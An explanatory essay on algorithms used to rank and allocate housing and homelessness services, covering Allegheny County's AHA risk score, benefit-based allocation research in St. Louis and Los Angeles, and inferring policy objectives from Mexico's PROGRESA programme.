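A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the first version from three models, which Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) describe in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*. Each model predicts whether one event will happen in the 12 months after an assessment:

- a stay in the county jail
- a behavioural-health admission to hospital paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes
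- four or more Medicaid-funded visits to an emergency room

The models use records of jail and court cases, medical and psychiatric treatment, child welfare, benefits and earlier homelessness services. Each model sorts people by risk into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 means the riskiest 5%. The county then converts each score into points. For example, a 20 is worth five points, and anything from 5 to 9 is worth one. The county adds up each person's points from the three models and divides people into tenths by their totals, which gives a final score from 1 to 10.

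The conversion favours people at extreme risk of one event over people at moderate risk of several. Someone with a score of 20 on the jail model gets at least five points, while someone with a 9 on all three models gets three points.

### What the targets leave out

The county treats the three events as indicators of harm. Each is a proxy, and each misses different people.

A jail booking reflects policing as well as behaviour, as it did in Los Angeles. Bookings in other counties don't count.

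The hospital target misses people who are seriously ill but avoid treatment, and people whose care Medicaid doesn't pay for. About a quarter of the assessments in the county's latest data were of people not on Medicaid, so the county could not see whether they went to hospital.

The emergency-room target has a sharp threshold. Three visits count for nothing, and four count as much as forty.

None of the three targets covers domestic violence. The county separately asks callers about it and reserves some beds for people fleeing abuse. The original design also had a fourth target, contact with substance-use services. The developers removed it in 2019 because it reduced accuracy, according to *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues, 2020), an audit the county commissioned from the consultancy Eticas. Poor accuracy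 is a good reason to drop a model, but it doesn't settle whether addiction should count as need.

Surprisingly, none of the three models predicted homelessness, although the audit's title describes AHA as a predictive system for "risk of homelessness". The table gives each tool's AUC, which measures how well it ranked people by risk (0.5 is chance). The figures come from the county's FAQs and Allegheny County DHS's methodology report, *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026).

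| Event within 12 months | Share of people assessed | VI-SPDAT | AHA before 2025 update | AHA after 2025 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health admission | 12% | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Four or more emergency visits | 24% | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Jail booking | 16% | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Any homelessness | 32% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

For five years, the county ranked people for housing by a score that hardly distinguished those who would remain or become homeless from those who wouldn't. This was a specification failure, because the models predicted jail and hospital use fairly well, which is what their designers had asked them to do.

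### Adding homelessness

In August 2025 the county added a fourth model, which predicts whether someone will use a shelter or have contact with street outreach workers. It makes up half of the score, and the other three models make up a sixth each. The county reasoned that supportive housing is very effective at preventing homelessness, so people at high risk of homelessness are the most likely to benefit.

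The new target also has gaps. Ben, on his brother's sofa, would not count as homeless unless he went to a shelter or met an outreach worker. The target also counts one night in a shelter the same as a year. This matters because most people who enter a shelter leave without help within weeks, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*. The paper estimates from past records, not a trial, that giving homes to people with long predicted stays would prevent 120% more shelter days than following the current federal priority criteria. This suggests that how long someone will be homeless is a better target than whether they will be.

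The update also had to correct for AHA's own effect on the data. Since 2020, people with high scores have been more likely to get homes. If a home keeps people out of jail, a model trained on their records could learn that the features behind a high score predict staying out of jail. The county trained the new models only on people who had not received housing, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the people who had. In the standard form of this method, someone who had a 50% chance of a home but didn't get one counts as two people, and someone who had a 10% chance counts as 1.1.

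This correction accounts only for differences that appear in the records. If caseworkers housed people who seemed to be in danger for reasons that were never recorded, the models will underestimate the risk for others like them.

### How much the weights matter

Giving homelessness half of the score is a judgement, and so was giving the original three targets equal shares. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, developed a way to measure how much such judgements matter. They cite AHA as an example of what they call an index model, which puts several predictions on a common scale and adds them up:

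score = α₁ŷ₁ + α₂ŷ₂ + α₃ŷ₃

Each ŷ is the prediction for one target, and the weights α are zero or more and sum to one. For each person, the researchers searched for two sets of weights that lead to different decisions. If such weights exist, whether the person gets the good depends on a choice of weights that someone could reasonably have made differently.

The test used data from a hospital programme for high-risk patients, not from AHA. The possible targets were the total cost of a patient's care, the avoidable part of that cost, and the number of active chronic illnesses. Changing the weights on these targets could move nearly 5% of patients into or out of the selected group. Switching between almost equally accurate models for a single target moved only 1% to 2%. The choice of target also changed the share of Black patients among the top 3% by more than ten percentage points.

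More than half of the patients in the top 10% stayed there whatever weights were used, so choosing them doesn't require agreement on the weights. An agency could run the same check on its own list and focus its debate on the people whose places depend on the weights.

The new weights in Allegheny's update reduced women's share of high scores. Among single people who scored 10, the share of women fell from 30% to 23%. Among families with a score of 7 or more, the share headed by women fell from 83% to 71%. The county attributes the change to men's higher risk of homelessness within a year (38%, compared with 26% for women). It also concludes that the update does not "substantially shift the allocation of resources", which is hard to accept because nearly a quarter of women's share of the top scores for single people went to men.

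The shift towards men may still be right. If the goal is to prevent homelessness and men face more of it, a good score should favour them. But women who stay with acquaintances or return to a violent partner to avoid a shelter would not appear in the records, so the recorded gap in risk between men and women may be larger than the real one.

### What clients and workers thought

The county ran five focus groups with clients before the launch. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020), people generally welcomed a shorter process with fewer painful questions, but some worried about clients with few records and about records that were wrong or incomplete.

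Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, asked for more specific criticism. They gave the tool a pseudonym, but their description matches AHA. They used eight comic strips to interview county workers, staff of housing providers, and people who were or had been homeless. Each strip covered one stage of building the system, such as choosing what to predict or which data to use. The first panels introduced the decision, and the researchers used a blank panel to ask participants what they would do. After participants answered, the researchers revealed what the county had done. They also showed participants anonymous comments from the other groups, so that a client could respond to a county worker without meeting one in person.

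People with no background in AI gave detailed criticism of the system's objective, its data and the way staff used it. Cheng and colleagues draw two concerns from the study. Official records may miss people's past circumstances and urgent needs, and the predicted events may not capture what it is like to be homeless. More accurate predictions of jail stays and hospital visits would not address either concern.

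### The county's case

The county argues that the alternative, the VI-SPDAT, was worse. It took about 45 minutes, asked about sex, drugs and self-harm, and predicted all four events less well than AHA does. Interviewers also have much less opportunity to inflate a client's answers when the score comes from records.

Some evidence suggests that the original targets captured a broader kind of harm. The developers did not train AHA to predict death, but people scoring in the top tenth were about twice as likely to die within a year as everyone else. Adding homelessness to the targets did not much weaken the link with death. Among people scoring 8 to 10, 4.4% died within a year under the updated score and 4.5% under the old one.

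The updated score also predicted homelessness better than the old one among new clients. Between March and May 2025, 19.0% of people with an updated score of 10 had a recorded episode of homelessness within two weeks, compared with 15.2% of those with an old score of 10 and 8.3% of everyone assessed.

According to the county, the Eticas audit raised few concerns about fairness and found that AHA did better than the VI-SPDAT for every protected group. The audit came out before the launch, so it could cover the predictions but not how staff would use them. Eticas advised the county to keep checking whether the right people were getting supportive housing.

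The tool is still in use as of 2026, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services*, and county staff now maintain it themselves. Automatic checks hold back unusual-looking scores until a person reviews them. Clients cannot opt out, but staff can raise a case for discussion if the score seems wrong. The county says race is not an input, but its 2026 methodology report lists race among the features it considered for the new models.

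### What happened to racial gaps

Cheng and colleagues studied what staff did with the scores. Their data cover 6,542 assessments of single Black or white adults between January 2018 and March 2022. About two-thirds took place before the switch, and the researchers calculated AHA scores for those too. They looked at who enrolled with a housing provider, which is a step towards a home but doesn't guarantee one.

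Staff did follow the new score. Before the switch, AHA scores had no clear relation to enrolment after controlling for age, gender and eligibility. Afterwards, each extra point raised the odds of enrolling by about a third.

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score, before | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average AHA score, after | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Enrolled with a provider, before | 14.5% | 17.6% |
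| Enrolled with a provider, after | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Assessed with the backup survey, after | 11.8% | 24.5% |

On average, Black clients scored lower than white clients under the VI-SPDAT and higher under AHA. Yet white clients remained about a fifth more likely to enroll, and Cheng and colleagues point to two reasons why the change in scores did not close this gap.

One is the backup survey, a shorter questionnaire made from the most predictive VI-SPDAT questions. Staff must use it when someone's records are less than 90 days old, or when the person has recently arrived, hasn't lived in the county consistently, or is fleeing domestic violence. White clients had less data in their records, so they got the survey about twice as often. Among clients ranked by survey score, 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients enrolled. The published percentages imply that the gap among everyone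 else was less than two percentage points.

The other is eligibility. Programmes reserve places for people who meet particular criteria, so even someone with a score of 10 can't take a vacancy they don't qualify for. White clients were more often chronically homeless or disabled, while Black clients were more often veterans. Adding eligibility and demographic information to the researchers' main model raised its measure of fit from 0.03 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect, so the score and race together explained much less about who enrolled than these other characteristics did.

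The study can't rule out an effect of AHA on the racial gap. Its estimates for high-risk clients suggest a narrower gap but are too imprecise to be conclusive. Only 399 people took the survey, and the racial difference among them was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for eligibility, mainly because the estimate became less precise. The county also switched to AHA during the pandemic, while it was changing its housing programmes, and the study had no comparison county.

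Vaithianathan, who led AHA's development, co-wrote the study, and the county reviewed the manuscript but could not block it. The main finding is unfavorable to the tool, so there is little sign that these ties softened it.

### A second score that can only help

When a client has both an AHA score and a survey score, the county uses the higher one. Taking the survey can therefore move someone up the list but never down.

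Suppose each score is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and the two are unrelated. The chance that both are k or lower is (k/10)². The chance that at least one is a 10 is then 1 − 0.81, or 19%, instead of 10% for a single score. The average of the higher score is

10 − (0² + 1² + 2² + … + 9²)/100 = 7.15

compared with 5.5 for a single score. Nobody's need has changed. The benefit is greatest for people who start low. Someone with a first score of 2 can expect to end up with 5.6, and someone with a 9 can expect 9.1.

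Two scores that measure the same risk should agree to some extent, which would make the gain smaller, and if they always agreed there would be no gain. But among the 399 people with both scores, Cheng and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02). These clients were unusual, since most took the survey because their records were thin, and a score based on thin records contains little information.

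The best defence of the rule is that a newcomer may have a low AHA score because the county knows nothing about her, and the survey corrects this. The rule is harder to defend for clients the county has good records on. Kuo and colleagues report that workers also turned to the survey when they thought a score didn't reflect someone's vulnerability. Workers can use it to get a score raised but not lowered.

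The extra draw explains only a small part of the racial gap. If Black and white clients had identical risks and took the survey at the rates in the table, 12.2% of white clients and 11.1% of Black clients would get a 10 under the invented scores. The county could remove this advantage by using the survey score alone for clients with few records and the AHA score alone for everyone else.

Since the 2025 update, the two scores have also measured different things. The survey still predicts the original three events, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but it barely predicts homelessness (AUC 0.55), which is half of what the main score measures. If the county still uses the higher of the two scores, a client can now reach the top of the list through the survey alone.

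### Drawing lots when predictions are uncertain

Fifty-eight percent of people with an updated AHA score of 10 have a recorded episode of homelessness within a year. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that agencies should often allocate partly by lottery when predictions are this uncertain.

They start from the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. A person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that she get it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, choosing one outright overrides the other's claim, while a lottery gives both a chance. Broome adds that if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim should still get some chance. So stronger claims should have better odds, but even weak claims should have some. A lottery with odds proportional to the strength of each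 claim meets both conditions.

Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objected that such a lottery could give a medicine to someone who would otherwise lose a finger and leave someone else to die. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. Suppose there are ten homes. The five people with the strongest claims get one each, and the next ten people draw lots for the other five. If the people in places 6 to 10 have an average risk of 50%, and the next five have an average risk of 46%, the lottery winners will have a risk of 48% on average, compared with 50% if the homes went to places 6 to 10.

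They tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the top quarter by predicted risk was right 63.3% of the time. Allocating half of the places by lottery near the cutoff reduced this by 0.8 percentage points. If accuracy fell by the same amount in Allegheny County, about six more of its 800 places a year would go to people who would have avoided the predicted harm, but hundreds of others would get a chance at a place.

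They also retrained the model on different samples of the data. People whom every version selected got a place, and people whom only some versions selected entered a lottery. With one type of model, this put 32% of the places into the lottery and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Another argument for a partial lottery is that if every agency uses a similar score, the same people miss out everywhere. In simulations with three or more agencies, a partial lottery reduced accuracy by about 2% and the share of people rejected by every agency by more than 20%. The argument also applies to a waiting list with regular vacancies, where someone who always ranks just below the cutoff never gets a home.

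Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lottery, though. If the best estimates of risk are 50% for Ana and 46% for Ben, giving Ana the home is still the better choice, however uncertain those estimates are. Uncertainty means that a lottery does only slightly worse than choosing by estimated risk, but an agency still needs a reason to use one. Jain and colleagues suggest that the apparent loss may not be real, but their Swiss results nearly always showed a small one. The case for a lottery therefore depends mainly on accepting Broome's view of claims or on some other benefit of drawing lots.

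A lottery near the cutoff also does not help people whose scores are badly wrong. A newcomer with few records and an AHA score of 2 would not be in the draw. Jain and colleagues propose a separate lottery for people who are unlike anyone in the training data, but in the Swiss test each of them would have had only a few percent chance of a place. Allegheny's survey helps such people more because it collects information about them. A weighted lottery based on a biased score would also give worse odds to the people the score underrates.

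The case for a lottery is strongest when people have tied scores, which is common on a ten-point scale. Choosing at random among people who score 10 does not lower the predicted risk of those who are housed. Chance already plays a part in who gets housing. The audit reports that staff try to reach a client three times in a day and then move on to the next person. A lottery would be fairer than favouring people who happen to be reachable by phone that day.

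Lotteries also let an agency learn whether housing works. Using Allegheny data, Wilder and Welle found in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) that partly random allocation could often achieve 90% of the best possible targeting of high-need people. Measuring a service's effect this way required at most about twice as many people as a full randomised trial.

Even so, an agency may be unwilling to let a lower-risk applicant overtake a higher-risk one in a draw for homes. In *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the county, suggest randomising which queue each applicant joins instead. A high-risk applicant might have an 80% chance of joining the first queue and a moderate-risk applicant a 30% chance. The agency then serves the queues in order, as usual. Comparing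 people with the same risk who joined different queues shows what difference a home made to those who got one only because of their queue assignment. AHA can't show this, because it predicts only what will happen to people who don't get a home.

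## St. Louis and Los Angeles: algorithms that assign housing by expected benefit

Researchers have used records from St. Louis and Los Angeles to design algorithms that estimate how much a home would help each person and assign housing where the estimated benefit is greatest. So far they have tested these algorithms only on past cases.

### Two rankings of the same people

Let p₀(x) be the chance that someone with recorded characteristics x will be homeless in two years without a home from the agency, and p₁(x) the chance with one. An agency that ranks by need puts the people with the highest p₀(x) first. An agency that ranks by expected benefit puts first the people with the highest

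p₀(x) − p₁(x)

Suppose there is one home and these are the invented risks.

| Applicant | Risk without the home | Risk with the home | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Ben | 50% | 15% | 35 points |
| Cara | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

Ranking by need puts Ana first, while ranking by expected benefit puts Ben first. An agency that wanted the best final result for its tenants would choose Cara, who would probably manage without public housing.

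If a home halved everyone's risk, ranking people by need and by expected benefit would always produce the same order. The rankings differ when the people at highest risk benefit less from the home on offer. Ana, for example, might need psychiatric care that doesn't come with the flat. A welfare weight can combine the two aims. If a point of risk reduction for Ana counts as much as w points for Ben, she should get the home when w is above 3.5.

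### The case for each objective

Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, takes these three rules from the political theorist Jon Elster. In his 1992 book *Local Justice*, Elster studied how institutions share out scarce goods and burdens, and argued that each field settles its own principles. Transplant lists favour the sickest patients. Some selective schools admit the pupils who will finish strongest, even if the school adds little. Military medics treat the people whom treatment will help most, and pass over those who will recover anyway and those they can't save.

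People who put need first can say that Ana has the strongest claim because she is worst off, and that poor prospects are no reason to take it away. The ten points also leave out much of what she would gain, such as sleeping indoors for as long as she keeps the flat. Das adds a social argument from transplants, where operating earlier on healthier patients might improve overall results but would make people feel that society could abandon them.

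People who put benefit first can reply that somebody goes without in either case. If a hundred homes go to people like Ana, ten fewer people are homeless two years later, compared with 35 fewer if the homes go to people like Ben. On this view, an agency that knows this and still houses people like Ana is failing 25 people it could have helped, who matter just as much even though they are harder to identify.

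Elster's idea doesn't settle the matter for homelessness, because both principles already operate there. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) point out in *Discretionary Trees* that under federal guidelines, caseworkers should put vulnerable people first, while funders judge agencies by how many households get out of homelessness. Letting every field decide separately is also risky, because a man whom the hospital, the housing agency and the job programme each consider a poor prospect could get nothing from any of them.

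### St. Louis: matching households to services

Kube, Das and Fowler, in *Community- and Data-Driven Homelessness Prevention and Service Delivery*, used records of 10,043 households that first sought help in St. Louis between 2009 and 2012. Agencies mostly served them in order of arrival. The four services were one-off financial help to prevent homelessness, emergency shelter, rapid rehousing, and transitional housing, which offers up to two years in shared accommodation with social services. A household "returned" if it asked for or received more help within two years of leaving.

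The raw return rates were 34% after transitional housing and 43% after emergency shelter. These rates don't show the effect of each service, because different kinds of households went into each. The researchers therefore trained a model called BART, which adds up many small decision trees, to estimate each household's chance of returning under each service it could have received. The model used 35 characteristics, such as income, health and number of children.

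An algorithm then assigned each week's arrivals. If pᵢₛ is household i's estimated chance of returning after service s, and zᵢₛ is 1 if it gets that service and 0 otherwise, the algorithm chooses the assignment that minimises

Σᵢ Σₛ pᵢₛ zᵢₛ

subject to a limit based on the places agencies had actually filled that week and what they cost.

The best assignment doesn't always give a place to the household that would do best in it. Suppose there are two households, one place in transitional housing and one in rapid rehousing. The first household has a 30% chance of returning to homelessness after transitional housing and a 45% chance after rapid rehousing. The second household's chances are 20% and 25%. The second would do better in transitional housing than the first, but giving it that place leads to 0.65 expected returns, while giving the place to the first leads to 0.55.

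The researchers also worked with local partners to turn the estimates into rules a person could follow. Households still at the prevention stage get financial help. Households with at least two of three problems (alcohol, drugs and disability) have priority for transitional housing, and other families with children have priority for rapid rehousing. Everyone else enters a lottery.

| Allocation | Estimated return rate | Estimated cost |
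|---|---|---|
| What agencies actually did | 27.8% | $5.47 million |
| Simple priority rules | 26.8% | $5.47 million |
| Optimised within the same budget | 26.2% | $5.47 million |
| Optimised without the budget limit | 25.6% | $6.84 million |

At the same cost, the optimiser cuts returns by about 1.7 percentage points, or 6% of the original rate. The simple rules achieve more than three-fifths of that reduction, which is a good argument for using rules that caseworkers can read. Spending 25% more lowers the rate by only about another half a percentage point. By these estimates, the four services don't differ enough for better matching to achieve much more.

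Households with several health problems gain most from the priority rules. Families with children do worse under the optimiser than under the old system. Households headed by women do relatively badly under every allocation, though less so under the priority rules. No allocation especially favours Black households, who make up about four-fifths of the total.

### How far to trust the estimates

Like Allegheny County's correction, BART cannot adjust for factors missing from the records. If staff offered transitional housing to people who seemed determined to stay sober, the model's estimate of the housing's benefit would include some of the effect of their determination.

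The estimated differences are also small compared with their uncertainty. For households that were already homeless, transitional housing lowered the chance of returning by an average of two percentage points more than rapid rehousing did, with a plausible range from 12 points better to 7 points worse. People with multiple health problems did six points better in transitional housing, but the same data had helped to define that group. The researchers had expected people with mental illness to do well there, and dropped mental illness from the definition after finding that they did relatively badly.

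Such errors matter more when an optimiser uses the estimates, because it picks the option that looks best. Suppose two services are equally good for everyone, but each estimate has a random error, typically of five points. Always choosing the service with the lower estimated risk would appear to cut returns by almost three points but would actually have no effect. BART reduces this problem by pulling extreme estimates towards the average, but the simulation still uses the same model's estimates to choose the new assignments and to evaluate them.

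### Los Angeles: a price that nobody pays

*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that assigns each person to a queue on arrival. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) warns that optimisers can cause distrust by producing different results for similar people. Matching households to services weekly can do this, because the service a household gets depends on who else arrived that week. Tang and colleagues' policy always sends people with the same recorded characteristics to the same queue.

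Let mᵗ(x) be the chance that someone with characteristics x stays out of homelessness after getting resource t, which may be supportive housing, rapid rehousing or nothing. Let πᵗ(x) be the probability that the policy gives that person t, and bᵗ the number of places of type t for each person who arrives. The policy should maximise

E[Σₜ πᵗ(X) mᵗ(X)], subject to E[πᵗ(X)] ≤ bᵗ for every t

The solution gives each resource a number μᵗ, which measures the chance of staying out of homelessness that the agency gives up by not using the place for someone else. This number is zero for getting nothing. Each person joins the queue with the highest mᵗ(x) − μᵗ, and each queue is first come, first served.

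Suppose supportive housing is the only resource and its price is 20 percentage points. A home would raise Ben's chance of staying out of homelessness from 50% to 85%. That gain of 35 points is more than the price, so he joins the queue. A home would raise Ana's chance from 20% to 30%, a gain of only 10 points, so she doesn't join. The algorithm sets the price so that about as many people join as there are homes. This brings back the market's way of rationing, but based on how much a home is expected to help a person rather than what they can pay.

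Tang and colleagues used records of 63,764 people assessed between 2015 and 2019. They trained the policy on the earlier years and tested it on the last two.

| Policy | Share staying out of homelessness |
|---|---|
| No housing for anyone | 54.3% |
| What Los Angeles actually did | 59.5% |
| Thresholds on the VI-SPDAT score | 59.8% |
| New policy | 62.5% |
| New policy with perfect foresight | 63.5% |

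The headline improvement of 5.16% is relative to the historical rate. In absolute terms it is 3.07 percentage points, or roughly 500 more people a year. If real, that is a large gain for a change that adds no homes.

Nobody knows what would have happened to these people under a different assignment, so the test relies on outcomes generated by models. Those models draw on the full set of records, including the test years, but like the policy, they assume that the records contain everything relevant that case managers used when deciding whom to house. Tang and colleagues think this is reasonable because the questionnaire covers so much. But *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports a local official's remark that the database may not record which disability a client has, so schizophrenia and a missing leg can look alike. Case managers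 often know which disability it is and can take it into account.

The measure of success is another weakness. A person counts as a success if the database shows no shelter stay or contact with street outreach in the following two years, so someone who dies, goes to prison or leaves the county can count as one too. If very frail people often die on the street soon after assessment, the model could predict that such people do well without a home and would gain little from one. This would be a specification failure, and more data of the same kind would reinforce the error.

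### When need and benefit agree

In the Los Angeles estimates, need and benefit barely conflict. A person's risk without help has a 93% correlation with their expected gain from the best available resource, and the policy gives more homes to people at higher risk. If the estimates are right, people like Ana are rare there, and an agency can largely avoid choosing between the two objectives.

The figure probably overstates the agreement, though. Both quantities use the same estimate of what happens without help. If the model puts someone's risk ten points too high, it also puts their gain ten points too high, so errors in that estimate make the two look more alike than they are. Need here means only the predicted chance of returning to homelessness, which leaves out suffering the database doesn't record.

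The policy also appears to shorten waits. In simulations, people wait an average of 30 days for supportive housing, compared with historical averages of 266 and 373 days for its two main types. But there were places for only about 23% of the people assessed, and under the policy the rest never join a queue. As in Hong Kong, the average wait does not count them. Someone in Ana's position would learn sooner that she would not get a home, which may be kinder than leaving her on a hopeless list for years, but she would also lose any chance of reaching the front.

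### Equal housing and equal outcomes

Los Angeles has housed Black and white homeless people at similar rates, but Black people have returned to homelessness more often. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang et al., 2022) proves that an agency can rarely equalise both housing rates and outcomes across groups.

Suppose the agency houses the same share r of groups A and B, with each group's recipients typical of that group. Without help, a share a of group A and b of group B would do well. A home raises those chances by τ_A and τ_B on average. The groups' outcomes are then a + rτ_A and b + rτ_B, which are equal only if

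r(τ_B − τ_A) = a − b

In the Los Angeles example with invented groups A and B, 50% of A and 30% of B get out of homelessness without help, and a home raises everyone's chance to 90%. A home adds 40 points for A and 60 for B. If both groups are housed at the same rate r, B's extra gain of 20 points times r must close the 20-point gap between them, so r must be 1. Equal housing rates therefore produce equal outcomes only if everybody gets a home. If B gained less from a home than A, equal housing rates could not produce equal outcomes.

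Treating people with the same risk alike doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 75% of low-risk people and 25% of high-risk people do well without help, and a home raises the high-risk figure to 55%. High-risk people make up 30% of group A and 70% of group B. Even if the risk score is perfectly accurate for both groups and the agency houses every high-risk person and nobody else, 69% of group A and 61% of group B do well, a gap of eight points.

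Jo and colleagues show that using estimates of benefit as well as risk can narrow such gaps. Using group membership directly can narrow them further, or close them completely if housing everyone in the worse-off group would more than make up for that group's disadvantage. But many agencies are not allowed to use race this way, and an agency that targets benefit to equalise outcomes may have to pass over some of the most vulnerable people.

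Tang and colleagues do use race in the versions of their policy that include fairness constraints. The algorithm adjusts the number of points it deducts for each group until the constraint holds. If it cut the deduction for Ana's group from 20 points to 8, she would join the queue, because 30 − 8 is more than 20. One version requires each minority group to get housing at least as often as white people, and another requires each group's outcomes to be at least as good as white people's. Both keep the estimated success rate at about 62.5%, and the first meets both requirements in the test. This doesn't contradict the proof, because "at least as good" is easier to meet than "equal".

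### What caseworkers did with their discretion

Before St. Louis adopted a scoring system, its caseworkers had to balance need and benefit themselves. Pokharel and colleagues tried to infer the caseworkers' priorities from 12,546 assignments made between 2007 and 2014. They first trained a very short decision tree to imitate the caseworkers, as a stand-in for the rules of thumb a busy person might use. The tree matched 9,481 decisions, and they treated the other 3,065 as uses of discretion.

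Caseworkers gave transitional housing to 688 households for which the tree predicted emergency shelter, and gave emergency shelter to 749 for which it predicted transitional housing. The researchers compared each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size, drawn from households with the same prediction. Both groups were less vulnerable than the random ones on a score built to resemble the VI-SPDAT. The 688 households also stood to gain more from transitional housing than their comparison groups did, while the 749 did not lose significantly more or less than theirs by getting shelter instead.

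This suggests that caseworkers, without seeing any predictions, made the standard choice for the most vulnerable households and used their discretion on others to improve results. That is encouraging, but the evidence is partly circular because the estimates of benefit come from a model trained on the outcomes of past assignments. If caseworkers chose households that would have done well anywhere, for reasons missing from the records, the estimates could reflect those households' good prospects rather than any benefit from the assignment. Some of the 3,065 decisions may also reflect which beds were free that day.

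A more complex model could predict almost all the assignments, which the researchers take as a sign that caseworkers were consistent. But consistent decisions can still be unfair. The short tree assigned many low-income men to transitional housing and many women to emergency shelters. An AI allocator trained to imitate these caseworkers would reproduce that pattern along with their good judgment.

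Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who must normally house the needier of two households but can override the rule a limited number of times. She should override only when the gain exceeds the value of saving the override for later. Suppose she has one override and two decisions left. If overriding gains nothing in half of all cases and an average of 20 points in the rest, the saved override is worth 10 points, so she should use it now for any gain above 10 points. She should wait if a few cases offer enormous gains, but use her overrides early if the gains are all similar.

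In the model, if every possible gain doubled, the value of waiting would double too, and the caseworker would override exactly as often as before. Someone supervising an AI allocator therefore can't tell from the number of overrides how much good they do. In the St. Louis records, overrides towards a service rose when places in it had just opened up, as the model predicts. They also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that.

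### What other people would choose

Members of the public disagree about the objective too. In *Just Resource Allocation?* (2022), Kube, Das, Fowler and Vorobeychik had 458 lay participants choose between two homeless households at a time, a test that researchers have since given to language models. Some participants put need first and others put outcomes first, and seeing predictions sharpened the split. An agency that averaged their answers would get a compromise that neither group had chosen. Showing people predictions can also change how they decide, so the agency couldn't treat predictions as neutral information.

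Asking people what they value also risks teaching an algorithm their prejudices. Das recalls the Seattle committee that chose who received dialysis in the 1960s, which relied heavily on "social worth" and so favoured people with money. An algorithm that learned its weights from that committee would have favoured them too.

Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 people who shape housing policy in Los Angeles and showed them the results of Tang and colleagues' approach. Those results included a predicted gain of 2%, or 300 people, not the later figure of 5.16%. During the interviews, four of the 13 became more positive about using AI for matching, and one opposed it throughout. The favorable responses call for some caution because two of the researchers had helped develop the tool.

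The policymakers disagreed about which kind of equality the algorithm should produce. One preferred equal housing rates across groups, fearing that a model built on past outcomes would repeat past neglect of Latino and Asian clients. Another objected that not everyone needs supportive housing, so equal rates could be the wrong goal.

They agreed more about the data, which they called "horrible", "messy" and "inaccurate a lot of times". One said that agencies record a client as housed but rarely find out whether the placement worked, which is the information an algorithm needs to estimate expected benefit. Clients of smaller agencies with poor records might also lose places to clients of better-organised ones.

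Some obstacles were unrelated to prediction. Undocumented people can't get supportive housing, some districts build very little of it, and clients can refuse what they are offered. One policymaker said that when a politician calls about a particular client, "we have to do it". Several policymakers were wary of telling people their place in a queue, because a wrong estimate could destroy a client's trust.

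Most wanted a person to keep the final say, although one worried that hurried case managers would start treating a suggestion as a rule. The projected gains assume that staff follow every recommendation. If staff overrode the tool to house someone like Ana, the estimated success rate would usually fall, and no one could tell from the figures alone whether they had made a mistake or deliberately put need first.

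## Mexico's PROGRESA programme: recovering an objective from past decisions

An algorithm that assigns housing by expected benefit needs someone to say what counts as a benefit and whose benefit counts most, which officials often find hard. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) argue that a policymaker can usually choose between two policies but struggles to state a full set of priorities. But officials have already made thousands of decisions, and a designer might try to infer the objective from those. AI researchers call the general version of this approach inverse reinforcement learning.

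An agency may put a household first because the household would benefit more or because the agency cares more about it, and the decision alone doesn't show which. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a way to separate these reasons and applied it to PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that Mexico launched in 1997. PROGRESA gave families cash rather than homes, but it ranked households and had a randomised trial showing who benefited, so the researchers could apply the full method. The homelessness records from St. Louis and Los Angeles came with no such trial.

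### From a ranking to a set of weights

The method treats the value of helping household i as

w(xᵢ) · (Σⱼ βⱼ Δvᵢⱼ + α)

Here Δvᵢⱼ is how much the programme improves outcome j, such as health, for that household. βⱼ is the value of that outcome implied by the policy, and α is the value of helping the household whatever the measured results. The welfare weight w(xᵢ) depends on characteristics such as income. The researchers first estimate the improvements, then look for the values of w, β and α that best explain the ranking.

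Suppose an agency has ranked four households for a programme that improves consumption and health. We ignore α, value a unit of consumption at 1 and a unit of health at b, and count gains to large households w times as much as gains to small ones.

| Place in the ranking | Household | Gain in consumption | Gain in health |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | small | 2 | 3 |
| Second | large | 3 | 1 |
| Third | small | 4 | 1 |
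| Fourth | large | 1 | 2 |

The agency gives large households more weight, although its ranking seems to favour small ones slightly. Small households come first and third only because they gain more. Comparing households of the same size puts limits on b, because w cancels out. The agency put the first household above the third, so 2 + 3b is more than 4 + b, and b is more than 1. It put the second above the fourth, so 3 + b is more than 1 + 2b, and b is less than 2. If b is 1.5, the second household is worth 4.5w and the third 5.5, so w is more than 1.22. The fourth is worth 4w, which must be less than 5.5, so w is less than 1.375.

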